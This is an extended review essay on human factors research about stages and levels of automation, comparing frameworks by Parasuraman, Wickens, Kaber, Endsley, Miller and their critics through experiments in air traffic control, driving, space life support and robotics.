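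Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002), in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, tested adaptive automation at each of the four stages. Forty students had to find aircraft on a radar screen and clear them to land. They could see only a small part of the screen at a time, through a window that they moved around. Clearing an aircraft took two clicks, one to make contact and one to give the clearance.

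Five groups of eight students did this task, four with a different stage automated and one with no help. For the acquisition group, the computer moved the window in a spiral and could lock it on to any aircraft it found. The analysis group had a table with each aircraft's speed, distance and risk of collision. The decision group had a table that ranked the aircraft by urgency. For the action group, the second click was automatic.

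The students also had to watch a gauge and correct it when it drifted. The computer switched the help on if a student's performance on the gauge fell well below their average in training, which counted as a sign of overload. It switched the help off when performance rose well above that average. The students received no warning of either change.

While the automation was on, the group with action automated cleared the largest share of aircraft, though its lead was only marginally significant. Students with acquisition or action automated did significantly better on the gauge than those with the analysis table. Kaber and colleagues concluded that people adapt better when adaptive automation handles sensing and acting than when it handles analysing and deciding.

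The analysis group is an example of how adaptive automation can go wrong. The switching rule was based on the assumption that help with the aircraft would free attention for the gauge. But the table took time to read, and these students did worse on the gauge when the table was on, so once it appeared, they were unlikely to do well enough for the computer to remove it. A designer who wants to use workload as a trigger first needs to know that the automation reduces workload.

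### What the stages leave out

Parasuraman and colleagues called their four stages almost certainly a gross simplification of human information processing. In most tasks the stages depend on each other and overlap in time, and people often cycle through them instead of moving straight from sensing to acting. An air traffic controller who suspects a conflict, for example, looks at the screen again, asks a pilot to report an altitude, and revises the plan while already carrying out part of it. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that designers still need a workable way to sort a machine's functions, and that this does not require a complete theory of the mind.

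Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set a stricter limit on automating decisions partly because unreliable automation might do more harm at the decision stage than at the information stages. But in 2000 they knew of only one study, by Crocoll and Coury, that had compared the stages directly.

Kaber and colleagues compared all four stages, but their study cannot settle the matter either, because it used only one tool for each stage. The analysis and decision tools put an extra table on the screen, so the students' trouble with the gauge might have come from the table rather than the stage. A better-designed analysis tool, such as one that draws a line between two aircraft about to collide, might have produced the opposite result.

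Kaber and colleagues' decision tool listed aircraft in order of priority and left the student to choose and act. On the 2000 model, such a list is moderately automated acquisition, because it organizes information without selecting an action. The National Research Council likewise counted converting data into a priority score as information automation. Kaber and colleagues treated the list as decision automation, and they had a reason, since a student who simply works down the list has let the computer decide. How to classify such a tool therefore depends partly on how its user treats it.

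## The view that stages and levels combine into one useful ordering

An automation profile shows where two systems differ, but a designer may also want to know which is more automated overall. Wickens, Linda Onnasch, Dietrich Manzey, Angelia Sebok and several colleagues call this the degree of automation. It rises when a machine does more of the work at one stage or takes on a later stage. They combine these changes because both take work away from the person. Both should therefore improve routine performance and make failures harder to handle.

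### From a definition to three postulates

Wickens and four colleagues wrote in a 2010 conference paper that designers could reach a higher degree of automation "by both higher levels within a stage and by including later stages". Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, adopted this definition and illustrated it with alarms. A master alarm only signals that something is wrong. An alarm that identifies the problem has a higher degree of automation, because it does more of the analysis. A system that also advises the operator how to respond has a higher degree still, because it helps with the decision too.

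Few people would dispute this order, since each system does everything the previous one does and something more. Other comparisons are less obvious, and in 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey stated the rules behind them. They needed the rules for a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier experiments. They proposed three postulates, which apply when everything else about the two systems is equal:

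- A higher level of automation is more automation.
- A later stage of automation is more automation.
- A combination of higher levels and more automated stages is therefore more automation.

The argument assumes these postulates, and no experiment in the meta-analysis tested them. A reader who rejects the second has no reason to accept the ordering. The group argued in defence that researchers already reason this way when they call one experimental condition more automated than another. The postulates also yield only an ordinal scale.

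The case for the second postulate depends on what the person has left to do. In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) describes the level of automation as how much of a person's mental and physical work the machine replaces. Automating a later stage also replaces work, and that work is particularly useful because choosing the actions helps an operator keep track of the system and so cope when the automation fails.

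The values built into a decision also cause trouble at later stages. A doctor may accept a machine's diagnosis but think its recommended treatment is mistaken, because the recommendation reflects a different weighting of the harm of an unnecessary operation against that of an untreated disease. A system that recommends treatment can therefore seem less reliable than a diagnostic tool that uses the same data.

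### The four cases

According to the 2014 meta-analysis, two systems can differ in four ways: pure levels, pure stages, aggregation and confound. An example from Wickens's talk, an aid that helps pilots avoid other aircraft, can illustrate all four. Wickens reduces the four stages of automation to two, assessing the situation and deciding what to do, with a low and a high level of help at each.

For assessment, the low-level aid shows all nearby aircraft, and the high-level aid shows only the one that is probably the greatest threat. For decisions, the low-level aid offers possible manoeuvres, such as a climb or a left turn, and the high-level aid picks one and may also carry it out. In the table, each profile gives the level of help with assessment first and with the decision second, where 0 is none, 1 is low and 2 is high.

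| Case | Version A | Version B | More automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure levels | Shows all nearby aircraft (1, 0) | Shows only the greatest threat (2, 0) | B |
| Pure stages | Shows all nearby aircraft (1, 0) | Offers a climb or a left turn (0, 1) | B |
| Aggregation | Shows all nearby aircraft (1, 0) | Picks the climb (0, 2) | B |
| Confound | Shows only the greatest threat (2, 0) | Offers a climb or a left turn (0, 1) | Not ranked |

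The pure-levels case needs only the first postulate, but the pure-stages case relies entirely on the second, because version A gives more help with assessment and version B gives more with the decision. Designers usually avoid this trade-off by adding the later stage to the earlier one. If version B both showed the traffic and offered manoeuvres, its profile would be (1, 1), and it would do everything that version A does. In the aggregation case, version B has both the later stage and the higher level, so the two postulates give the same ordering.

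The postulates conflict in the confound case, where version A has the higher level and version B the later stage, and they contain no rule for trading one against the other. If every step counted equally, version A would be more automated, by 2 to 1. If one step of help with the decision counted as much as three steps of help with assessment, version B would be more automated, by 3 to 2. Choosing between these answers requires knowing how much automation each step adds, which requires an interval or ratio scale for both stages and levels. Onnasch's group had no confidence that anyone had constructed such a scale, or that anyone could.

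Refusing to rank confounds matters little in the example, where the four aids form six pairs and only one is a confound. It did not affect the meta-analysis, because none of its 18 experiments compared two systems of this kind. But buyers, unlike experimenters, have to choose from what is on the market. A hospital choosing between an excellent diagnostic tool and a modest treatment adviser could not use the degree of automation to rank them. Other researchers have since examined the formal question of whether the other three cases amount to an ordinal scale.

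### Comparing versions of one system

The ordering is easiest to apply when a designer is deciding how much of a single system to automate. Manzey and colleagues did this with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally ran by itself. When a valve leaked or stuck, or a sensor failed, an operator had to identify the fault, order the right repair, and keep the oxygen and pressure in range by hand for the minute the repair took.

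Fifty-six engineering students worked in four groups of 14. One group had no help. The second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and the third had one that also listed the necessary actions. The fourth group's aid did both and carried out the actions once the student confirmed. Each aid therefore added a stage to the one before. The students worked for five 40-minute blocks, with the aids available only in the middle three.

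With the most automated aid, students took an average of 20.9 seconds to identify a fault, against 28.3 seconds with the diagnosis alone and 28.5 with the diagnosis and the list, even though all three aids gave the same diagnosis. The students with the most automated aid apparently accepted it faster, and they checked it less thoroughly when a check required extra steps. Automating the last stage had changed how people behaved at an earlier one. A designer who considered each stage separately might not have expected this. The times also show that equal steps in rank can have unequal effects. Identification took almost the same time with the first and second aids, but over seven seconds less with the third.

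The drawbacks followed the ordering less closely. In the last block, when the students worked without an aid, those who had used the two less automated aids controlled the oxygen better than at the start, while those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues describe the evidence for this difference as weak. Each aid also gave one wrong diagnosis, near the end of the fourth block. Six students using the least automated aid followed the wrong diagnosis, as did seven using the middle one and five using the most automated one, so the degree of automation made no clear difference. In the group without an aid, 13 of the 14 students identified the same fault correctly.

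Experiments like this are slow, and astronauts' time is expensive. In *Automation for Human-Robotic Interaction*, Sebok, Wickens and Gacy (2011) described a tool they were developing so that NASA could compare designs for controlling a robotic arm before building them. It connected a simulation of the arm to a computer model of its operator. A planner would specify the mission, what to automate, how reliable the automation was and how it might fail. The tool would then predict the operator's performance, workload and situation awareness.

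Sebok and colleagues started from a grid of stages and levels. The operator has more cameras than the three screens can show, so somebody has to choose the views. At a low level of decision automation, the computer recommends several views. At an intermediate level it recommends three, and at a high level it displays the best three unless the operator overrides it. The grid gave the team a list of designs to try, in an order that suggested what to look for.

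### Pooling experiments and finding where costs rise

A single experiment of this kind is usually small, and its results may not apply to other machines. Combining experiments is difficult because one may measure time in seconds and another the percentage of correct decisions. The experiments also test different kinds of automation. Manzey and colleagues, for example, cite a study by Sarter and Schroeder of two aids for pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, neither of which resembles a life-support system. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, and the other also recommended a response.

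Onnasch's group used ranks to make the studies comparable. Within each experiment, manual work had rank 0, the least automated version rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. The group also ranked the versions by how well people performed with them, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. It then measured how closely the two rankings agreed in each experiment and averaged the results.

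The researchers only need to tell which of two versions of the same aid is more automated, because they compared ranks only within an experiment. An icing aid with rank 2 need not be as automated as a life-support aid with rank 2. Across the experiments, higher degrees of automation went with better routine performance and worse performance after a failure.

The ordering can also help a designer decide how much to automate. Suppose operators take 5 seconds longer than usual to recover when the least automated version of a tool fails, 6 seconds longer with the next two versions, and 25 seconds longer with the most automated one. If recovery time matters, the designer should probably choose the third version, which has most of the benefits of automation and slows recovery only slightly more than the first. Where failures are harmless, as with most office equipment, the fourth may still be the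 best choice. Ranking the versions by degree of automation is enough to find where recovery time jumps, but not to show whether it rises in a straight line or a curve.

The 2014 meta-analysis placed the jump between automation that analyses information and automation that selects actions. Wickens's talk described an experiment with a simulated robotic arm that fits this. Some participants steered the arm manually, some followed an orange guide line, and some had an autopilot that followed the line. The guidance was correct for six trials, but on the seventh the line led into a table and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. The autopilot gave the best results when the guidance was correct and the worst when it was wrong. The guide line improved on manual control when it was correct, and reduced performance very little when it was wrong.

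Advocates of the ordering attach conditions to such tests. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply to critics by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, argues that the automation whose degree varies must be the thing that fails. If a valve in a power station breaks while the operator's aid keeps working, a more automated aid may well help. Wickens and colleagues also want researchers to measure both routine and failure performance, since the claim is about a trade-off between them. These demands are reasonable, but they narrow the claim to failures of the automation itself. Wickens and colleagues also concede that the meta-analysis had few studies of professional operators in realistic settings, and that its application to complex workplaces remains open.

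### Two defences from 2018

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on models of human-automation interaction. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, its papers addressed the worry that research methods were lagging behind the automation of cars, trucks and drones. The issue opened with an article by David Kaber on the assumptions behind types and levels of automation. Wickens and Mica Endsley both defended the levels, for different reasons.

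Wickens's article, *Automation Stages and Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that designers can simplify or elaborate the model to suit their needs. The later NASA talk does both. Its simplified grid of two stages and two levels is easier to use than four stages with up to ten levels, but it loses detail. Manzey and colleagues' second and third aids would both fall under decision and action, so a difference of stage would become a difference of level. The aids would stay in the same order, but a designer could no longer see that the important change was in who carried out the actions.

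The talk also discusses transparency, meaning a display that shows what the automation is doing and why, or the data it is using. Wickens describes a study in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft. After a period of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring the aircraft too close to a third aircraft. Half the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft from the side, so differences in altitude were visible. Those with the display handled this first failure much better than the others, and their routine performance was slightly better too.

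This means designers may be able to make automation failures less serious without giving up the benefits of automation. But it also means that two systems with the same degree of automation can fail with very different severity, so the degree alone is a poor guide to how serious a failure will be. Wickens notes that the study did not include a less automated aid and that the full experiment has yet to be done.

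Another elaboration models where the operator will look. The chance of looking at a display rises with how noticeable it is, how often the operator expects it to change, and how valuable its information is. It falls with the effort of moving the eyes to the display. An operator with a reliable autopilot has less reason to watch the arm and may miss an error as a result. According to Wickens, the model accurately predicted how much performance dropped when the automation failed in the robotic arm experiment. The ordering by itself predicts only which version will do worse, not by how much.

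The title of Endsley's 2018 article, *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*, is also its main claim. She is concerned with what she calls the automation conundrum. The more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about what is happening and the less likely they are to be able to take over (Endsley, 2017, *From Here to Autonomy*). Even with better technology, designers must therefore still decide how much the machine should do, as long as somebody may have to step in.

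In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, a talk from the same year as the article, Endsley (2018) treats level as one of several choices. The designer decides which functions to automate, how much of each to automate, and when the level should change. Another choice is how detailed the operator's instructions must be. An operator might control a drone by hand, program its movements, call up a prepared manoeuvre or give it a goal. The interface also matters, because the operator has to understand what the automation is doing and predict what it will do next.

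Endsley's defence is more modest than Wickens's. Her levels include help with situation awareness, decisions and implementation, so they already cover much of what Wickens calls stages. But her argument doesn't require every design to fit into a single order. A designer could reject the postulate that automating a later stage always counts as more automation and still agree with Endsley that how much a machine does is one of the main things to get right.

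## The view that levels are worth keeping but need finer description

David Kaber, who devised the rival ten-level scale with Endsley, also wants to keep levels, but he thinks they leave out too much about the people who work at them. A table of levels lists what the machine does and what remains for the person. Researchers then assume how the person will respond, often before anyone has described how people behave at that level. Kaber's opening article in the 2018 special issue refers to this assumption in its subtitle, *Presumptive Aspects of Frameworks of Types and Levels of Automation*. His 2002 experiment, in which a table meant to free students' attention occupied it instead, shows how such an assumption can fail.

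Kaber acknowledged that individual experiments on levels had produced conflicting results, according to *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a reply by Jamieson and Skraaning, who work on nuclear control rooms. He also accepted that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, where teamwork and trust matter too. He wrote that levels would be of little use in design if nobody could connect them to observed performance.

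Kaber still favored keeping levels because they are handy and human factors researchers had nothing better to offer designers. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) wrote that researchers should describe how people respond to each level and build more detailed frameworks from those descriptions. A designer could then look up a division of tasks and see its likely effects on performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong.

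### The driver at Level 3

Kaber's example was the scale for cars from the engineering body SAE International, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. SAE International (2016) defines these levels by the role the design expects of the driver, regardless of what the driver actually does. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of watching it. This makes sense for a standard that must classify a car before anyone has driven it, but whether a driver can take over in time depends on what the driver was actually doing.

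The difference matters most at Level 3, conditional automation. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the American road safety agency, describes a car that handles all aspects of driving while the driver remains available to take over on request. According to EE World Online, Kaber wanted the driver at Level 3 to be more involved in navigating, watching the surroundings, monitoring the system and intervening.

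Suppose a Level 3 car on a motorway approaches roadworks where the lane markings have disappeared, and signals the driver to take over. The official description covers the request and the driver's duty to respond. The kind of description Kaber wants would also record whether drivers had usually seen the warning signs and knew which lane was closed in the minute before the request, and how long they then took to start steering. A designer could use that information to judge whether ten seconds' notice is enough.

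Kaber's example, however, seems to combine a finding with a recommendation. Other researchers can check a record of what drivers do at Level 3, but saying that those drivers should watch the road more changes the level. More detail about a level is useful only if it leaves the level the same. In NHTSA's guide, the driver of a Level 2 car drives and monitors, while at Level 3 the system drives. If the driver has to keep watching the road, the car has moved some way back towards Level 2.

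Kaber's 2019 talk gives another reason to describe drivers as well as cars. He divides road hazards into three groups: simple and frequent ones that the automation can handle, harder ones that a driver can handle after taking over, and some that neither can handle. Drivers who leave the simple hazards to the car get less practice, so they may lose the skill to handle the harder ones before engineers automate those too. The level of automation is the same in a driver's first week with a car as it is five years later, but the driver's ability to take over may have changed.

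### What one level hides in an e-mail filter

Christopher Miller, who designs systems for delegating work to machines, questioned in a commentary in the same issue whether better levels were the place to start. People and machines can work together in ways that vary continuously and in many respects at once. Any set of levels divides these possibilities into groups and treats everything in a group as alike, which Miller calls discretization. This can be very useful if the details it removes are only a distraction. Kaber later summarized the argument similarly, saying that levels can highlight some of the causes of human performance but lose details that a designer needs.

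Miller's example was an e-mail filter. Suppose a filter scores each message from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be junk. It rejects everything above 95 without notifying the user. Messages from 80 to 95 go to a junk folder, where the user can look for them. Messages from 50 to 80 arrive in the inbox with a banner that suggests deleting them, and the rest arrive as normal.

On the 2000 version of the ten-level scale, the silent rejections are at level 10. The junk folder is near level 8, because the user finds out what the filter did only by looking. The banner is at level 4, because it makes one suggestion that the user can ignore. Level 10 would describe the whole filter poorly, because the user makes the final decision on many messages. An average of about 7 would be worse, because no message is handled at that level.

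Splitting the filter into stages does not solve the problem, because all three treatments differ at the same stage, the decision about what to do with a message. Even within a single treatment, either the user or the software may have made that decision. The user may have written a rule that sends one shop's newsletters to the junk folder, while the filter has learned by itself to send another shop's there.

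Other differences are matters of degree. If the user lowers the threshold for the junk folder from 80 to 60, the filter will hide more messages, including more genuine ones, but no level of automation will change. The filter's effect also depends on the user's habits. Someone who opens the junk folder every morning will find a job offer that landed there by mistake, while someone who never opens it will miss the offer, almost as if the filter had silently rejected it.

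Kaber hoped that more detailed levels would lead to better models of how people work with automation. Miller thought the models had to come first, because without a good one researchers cannot tell which differences matter to the user and which a set of levels can safely ignore.

### Writing down a delegation

Miller had proposed another kind of description more than a decade earlier. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, compares automation to a subordinate who receives work from a supervisor, and describes the handover on three dimensions:

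- *Abstraction* is how broad the task is. "Get me to Los Angeles on Monday" leaves more to an assistant than an instruction to book a non-stop flight on a particular website.
- *Authority* is how far the assistant can go without checking. One may need approval for every booking, while another simply hands over the tickets.
- *Aggregation* is how many resources the assistant controls, such as a spending limit of $100 or $5,000.

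A system is more automated if it rises on any of these. Authority has seven steps. At the first, the machine has none. At the second it monitors and criticizes the person's plan, at the third it recommends a plan, and at the fourth it carries out a plan once the person approves. At the fifth it acts unless the person overrides it. At the top two steps the person can no longer intervene. The machine still reports what it did at the sixth, but at the seventh it has full authority and reports nothing.

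These steps resemble the ten levels, but a designer using Miller's scheme breaks a mission into smaller tasks and then writes down an authority for each task and each resource, rather than picking one step for the whole system. Miller's example is a mission in which an uncrewed aircraft photographs a target. The table combines several of Miller's illustrations.

| What the person hands over | Authority | What the machine may do |
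|---|---|---|
| Getting an aircraft into the air | Approval | Propose a plan and wait for a yes |
| Flying to the target | Full | Choose a route and fly it without reporting |
| Photographing the target | Recommend | Suggest how to do it and leave the decision to the person |
| Finishing the mission | Inform | Finish it and report what it did |
| Using the company's own aircraft | Full | Use it without asking |
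| Using the battalion's aircraft | Approval | Ask first |

The person could also hand over less at a time by ordering each leg of the flight separately, which would lower the abstraction and leave the authority unchanged. The scheme can also include fixed policies, such as rules of engagement that require a person to approve every weapon release. The designer then enters "approval" as the upper limit for any task that includes a release.

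Miller sees the four stages of the 2000 model as only a coarse grouping of tasks like these. A designer would write that the machine decides where to point the sensors and reports its decisions, rather than that information acquisition is highly automated. Parasuraman, first author on the 2000 model, came to share much of this approach. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, he and Miller redefined a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorizations tied to tasks.

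The form of the instruction also matters. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, distinguishes five forms: a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to include, and a set of priorities. A machine given a goal should reach it by any available means, while a machine given a plan should follow it whatever the outcome. If cloud covers a target to be photographed, the machine with a goal would look for a gap, while the machine with a plan would fly the planned route and photograph the cloud. The ten levels do not distinguish these two cases, although the difference would matter to a commander.

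### Whether more detail improves prediction

Finer categories can reveal effects that coarse ones hide. For example, Manzey and colleagues found that students accepted diagnoses faster only with the most automated aid. However, the researchers discovered this by measuring how students behaved, and the finer categories helped them record the effect but not predict it.

The number of categories also grows quickly. With seven steps of authority for each of the four tasks in the photography mission, there are 2,401 ways to delegate it, before counting the resources. Testing each one on 14 people, the size of Manzey's groups, would take more than 33,000 participants. This is impractical, so a designer has to assume that most of the differences have little effect, and needs a theory to identify the ones that matter. Miller's objection to levels therefore applies to Miller's own dimensions when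 they are used to make predictions. Miller proposed them mainly as a vocabulary for setting up experiments and controlling automation during a mission, and they work well for those purposes.

Even a very detailed description is incomplete. Miller (2014) points out in *Trust and Delegation* that instructions save effort only if they leave things unsaid. A captain who calls for a long pass in American football does not have to tell the players not to shoot their opponents. Machines have far fewer of these shared assumptions, though some return to a set point if they lose contact with the operator. Two aircraft with identical entries in the table above could therefore behave very differently in a situation the designer had not thought of.

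In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) named each level of an eight-level NASA scale and stated whether the person at that level is in the loop, on the loop (watching and able to intervene) or out of it. They then used this scale to design two control screens for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. At Level 4, "task delegation", the software proposes tasks and the operator selects one. At Level 6, "goal delegation", the software works out the tasks from the operator's goals and starts the best one, and the operator can intervene only afterwards.

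Two naval experts assessed both screens in a scenario that grew more urgent, and neither level was clearly better throughout. The team then designed a mixed version, which two other experts assessed. In this version, the software gathers and interprets information at roughly Level 6, but the operator has more say in the decisions. Even the final action stage needed two levels. The boats can make routine manoeuvres to keep clear of each other on their own, but anything that might escalate a confrontation goes to the operator first.

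This supports Miller's point that one level rarely fits a whole system. It is weak evidence for better prediction, because it consists of four experts' opinions about designs, with no measurements of operator performance. The new names also obscure an important distinction that the ten-level scale of 1978 already made, between waiting for approval and acting unless someone objects. van Tuijn and colleagues class Level 4 as in the loop, but if the operator selects nothing in time, the software carries out its own proposal. Actions they call "human-approved" can likewise start when a countdown runs out.

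For a proper test, researchers could fit a coarse scheme and a detailed one to the same set of existing systems, then compare how well each predicts operators' performance with a new system. Comparing their fit to the existing systems isn't enough, because the detailed scheme has more categories and will nearly always fit better. In the extreme case, where every system has its own category, the scheme can't be used to predict performance with a new one.

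Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will make the predictions more accurate, and suspect that the concept of levels is itself the problem. They also reject the argument that researchers should keep levels until they have a replacement, because they think that argument hinders the search for one.

In the 2019 talk, Kaber went through the commentaries and gave most of them a place in the design process. Designers would start with an ordinary scale, such as the one he devised with Endsley, to find workable ways of dividing the tasks. When working out the design, they would use detailed descriptions of each level and base their forecasts on data from older systems. Once the new system was in use, they would use its performance data to improve the descriptions for the next one. During testing and operation, they would draw on Miller's ideas about how people and machines negotiate tasks.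 This gives levels a more modest role, as one method among several.

*Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2017), a commentary that largely agrees with Kaber, warns that human factors research is not keeping pace with technology. It recommends richer models, more field studies and greater use of the data that automated systems now collect. Using these data is more practical than describing every level from scratch, but it requires a similar older system to learn from. For a new model of car, records from the previous one may be a good guide to how drivers will behave. If a software update changes when the car asks for help, researchers may have to start collecting again.

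## The view that levels are the wrong way to describe automation

Kaber and Miller disagree about how finely to describe a division of work, but other researchers think the division itself is the wrong thing to describe. In 2018 John Lee, who studies automated driving, contrasted two perspectives on automation, "who does what" and "how to work together". *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) explains the difference with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The first perspective covers one driver and one device, which now handles the speed. The second also includes the other automation in the car, other road users, and any operators or automated systems outside the car.

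The wider view can matter even for a device as simple as cruise control, which has the same level of automation on an empty motorway as in heavy traffic. But in traffic, other drivers keep pulling into the gap it leaves, and the driver behind has to react each time it brakes.

### Whether automation replaces work or changes it

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to any method that assumes a machine can replace a person in part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at" and is a nickname for the Fitts list and its successors. Dekker and Woods argue that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They see no point in refining the lists and would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

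Critics call the assumption the substitution myth. In the 2013 essay *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, including Woods, explain that automating part of a task makes the person and the machine depend on each other in new ways, and somebody then has to manage those dependencies.

Seppelt and colleagues list five tasks that a driver has without automation: working the pedals, steering, watching the surroundings, watching how the vehicle performs, and responding in an emergency. At SAE Level 2, for example, the car takes over the first two, but the driver gains three new ones: monitoring the automation, responding to its messages, and deciding whether conditions are suitable for using it. The driver now has six tasks instead of five. These may still be less work, but they require different skills, such as knowing how the system behaves in various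 situations.

The driver's old tasks do not stay intact either. At Level 2, the driver must still respond to hazards, usually by braking or steering, which are the tasks the car has supposedly taken over.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds the historical complaint that Fitts's kind of engineering aimed from the start to make people perform as reliably as the machines they were compared with. This is a little harsh on Fitts and his colleagues, who advised against making people monitor machines because people are bad at it.

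The best reply to the substitution argument is that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens accept it. They wrote at the start of their 2000 paper that automation changes human activity, often in ways its designers did not intend, rather than simply replacing it. This is why their procedure requires designers to test each provisional level for its effects on people. Researchers who use levels, such as Manzey and colleagues with their diagnostic aids, have also produced some of the clearest evidence of such changes.

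The 2000 model therefore avoids the error that Dekker and Woods describe. But designers who use it have to find out by testing how the work changes, and the level does little to help them predict it. Dekker and Woods's own question, though, leaves out who does what. A designer who wants a controller to get along with a conflict-resolution tool must still decide which of them sends the instruction to the aircraft.

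### One obstacle, described two ways

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich answered Kaber in the 2018 special issue with a method for working out how a person and a machine depend on each other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, had already set the method out in detail. It covers both help that a machine cannot do without and help that merely makes the work go better, such as a warning or a progress report. To support either kind, a design may need three properties:

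- *Observability*: each side can see what it needs to know about the other's state, the task and the surroundings.
- *Predictability*: each side can rely on what the other will do when planning its own actions.
- *Directability*: each side can influence what the other does.

The designer finds out where these are needed by filling in an interdependence analysis table. Its rows break the job into steps and list the knowledge and abilities that each step requires. For every possible arrangement of the team, the designer uses one column to rate the performer's ability to do each step alone and another to rate what a teammate could contribute. In the first column, green means the performer can do the step, yellow means it is not fully reliable, orange means it has some ability but not enough, and red means it has none. In the second, red means no help is possible, orange means the performer needs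 help, yellow means help would make the step more reliable, and green means help would make it more efficient.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from a 2001 thesis by Terrence Fong. The robot can steer around obstacles but sometimes misjudges whether it could drive through one, so the performer's entry for that judgement is yellow. The entry for support is also yellow, because a person at a distance could often judge better. If the designer decides to use this help, the design must meet three requirements.

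| Property | What the step requires | Fong's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | The person can see the obstacle | A handheld computer shows a picture of it |
| Predictability | The robot asks for help before going on | A question appears whenever the robot is unsure |
| Directability | The person's judgement changes what the robot does | A yes or no determines what it does next |

Fong's robot decided for itself if nobody answered in time. The closest match on the 2000 version of the ten-level scale is level 6, at which the computer acts unless the person steps in within a limited time. A robot that asked the same question without showing a picture would also be at level 6, even though the person could only guess. The level also doesn't show that this is the judgement the robot needs help with.

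Yet the level covers whether the robot goes ahead without an answer, which the three requirements leave open. A robot that waits indefinitely and one that goes ahead after ten seconds could both meet them, but the first might stand in front of a clump of grass all afternoon and the second might drive into a rock. A designer needs to settle this as well as the picture.

The table also keeps the division of labour, since each arrangement in it begins with who performs the step. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, complain that established approaches, from function allocation to adaptive automation, all use levels to decide who gets which task. Their own method also assigns tasks, but it includes how the other party can help.

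A later project shows how useful this addition can be. In 2013 Johnson's team entered the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a link that delayed signals by at least half a second. One of the three tasks was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve.

The team tried to automate the grasp by recording the actions of a successful attempt and playing them back. This failed repeatedly, because the robot could not check its own grip and the playback gave the operator no chance to do so. Next, the team let the operator step through the recording and see each action in advance, but any failure still meant abandoning the recording and making a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. Over five runs of the hose task in the contest,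 the team used 50 of these recordings. Eight failed, and the operator recovered each time.

All three versions would probably count as batch processing on Endsley and Kaber's scale, because the person chose the steps and the computer carried them out. A supporter of levels could answer, as Endsley does, that the interface is a separate choice which designers must also get right. That is a fair defence of keeping levels, but it implies that of two systems at the same level, one can work and the other fail because their interfaces differ.

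### Faulty concepts or missing facts

Jamieson and Skraaning start from the poor record of levels in prediction. Fitts and colleagues wanted a research programme to measure how well people and machines do various tasks. In 1985 Price, who reviewed function allocation methods, judged that the necessary data did not exist and probably never would. Jamieson and Skraaning think Price has turned out to be right, but they also doubt that more data would help.

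Jamieson and Skraaning take their reasoning from Jordan, who wrote in 1963 that when a science is stuck despite hard work, the cause is probably "the use of faulty concepts" that keep it from ordering its facts, rather than a shortage of facts. Jordan was writing about function allocation, and they apply his argument to levels. They find no systematic flaw in how researchers ran the experiments, so they suspect the concept of levels itself. They point to weak results with experienced operators, including their own results from a nuclear control room simulator, and to airlines and drilling engineers who tried levels and found them of little use.

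Jordan's argument works only if the facts are available, but Jamieson and Skraaning themselves say that data from complex workplaces are scarce. They also accept that levels may give useful predictions for simple workplaces. Both points could equally be true of a sound concept that researchers have hardly tested outside the laboratory. Their subtitle is about throwing the baby out with the bathwater, but they conclude more mildly that faulty concepts are as likely an explanation as insufficient facts.

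Jamieson and Skraaning have a reason to expect that more data would not extend the predictions to complex workplaces. Following Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents, they hold that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges in ways nobody can predict. If this is right, it counts against any general predictive model, including one based on interdependence. They seem willing to accept that, and prefer to build prototypes, try them with operators in realistic simulators, and draw design principles from the results.

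Their other criticism is that thinking in levels has kept researchers from asking some important questions. While working on ideas for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many automatic agents, each responsible for a component or subsystem, or with a single agent representing them all. They also had to decide whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation, and whether the others should be able to follow the exchange. They found no useful guidance on these questions in the research on levels.

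Two plant designs can both be at level 5, where the automation proposes an action and waits for approval, yet cause different problems for the crew. If each automatic controller sends its own request, two operators may approve actions that work against each other. If a single agent resolves these conflicts before requesting approval, the crew might lose track of which pump is in trouble.

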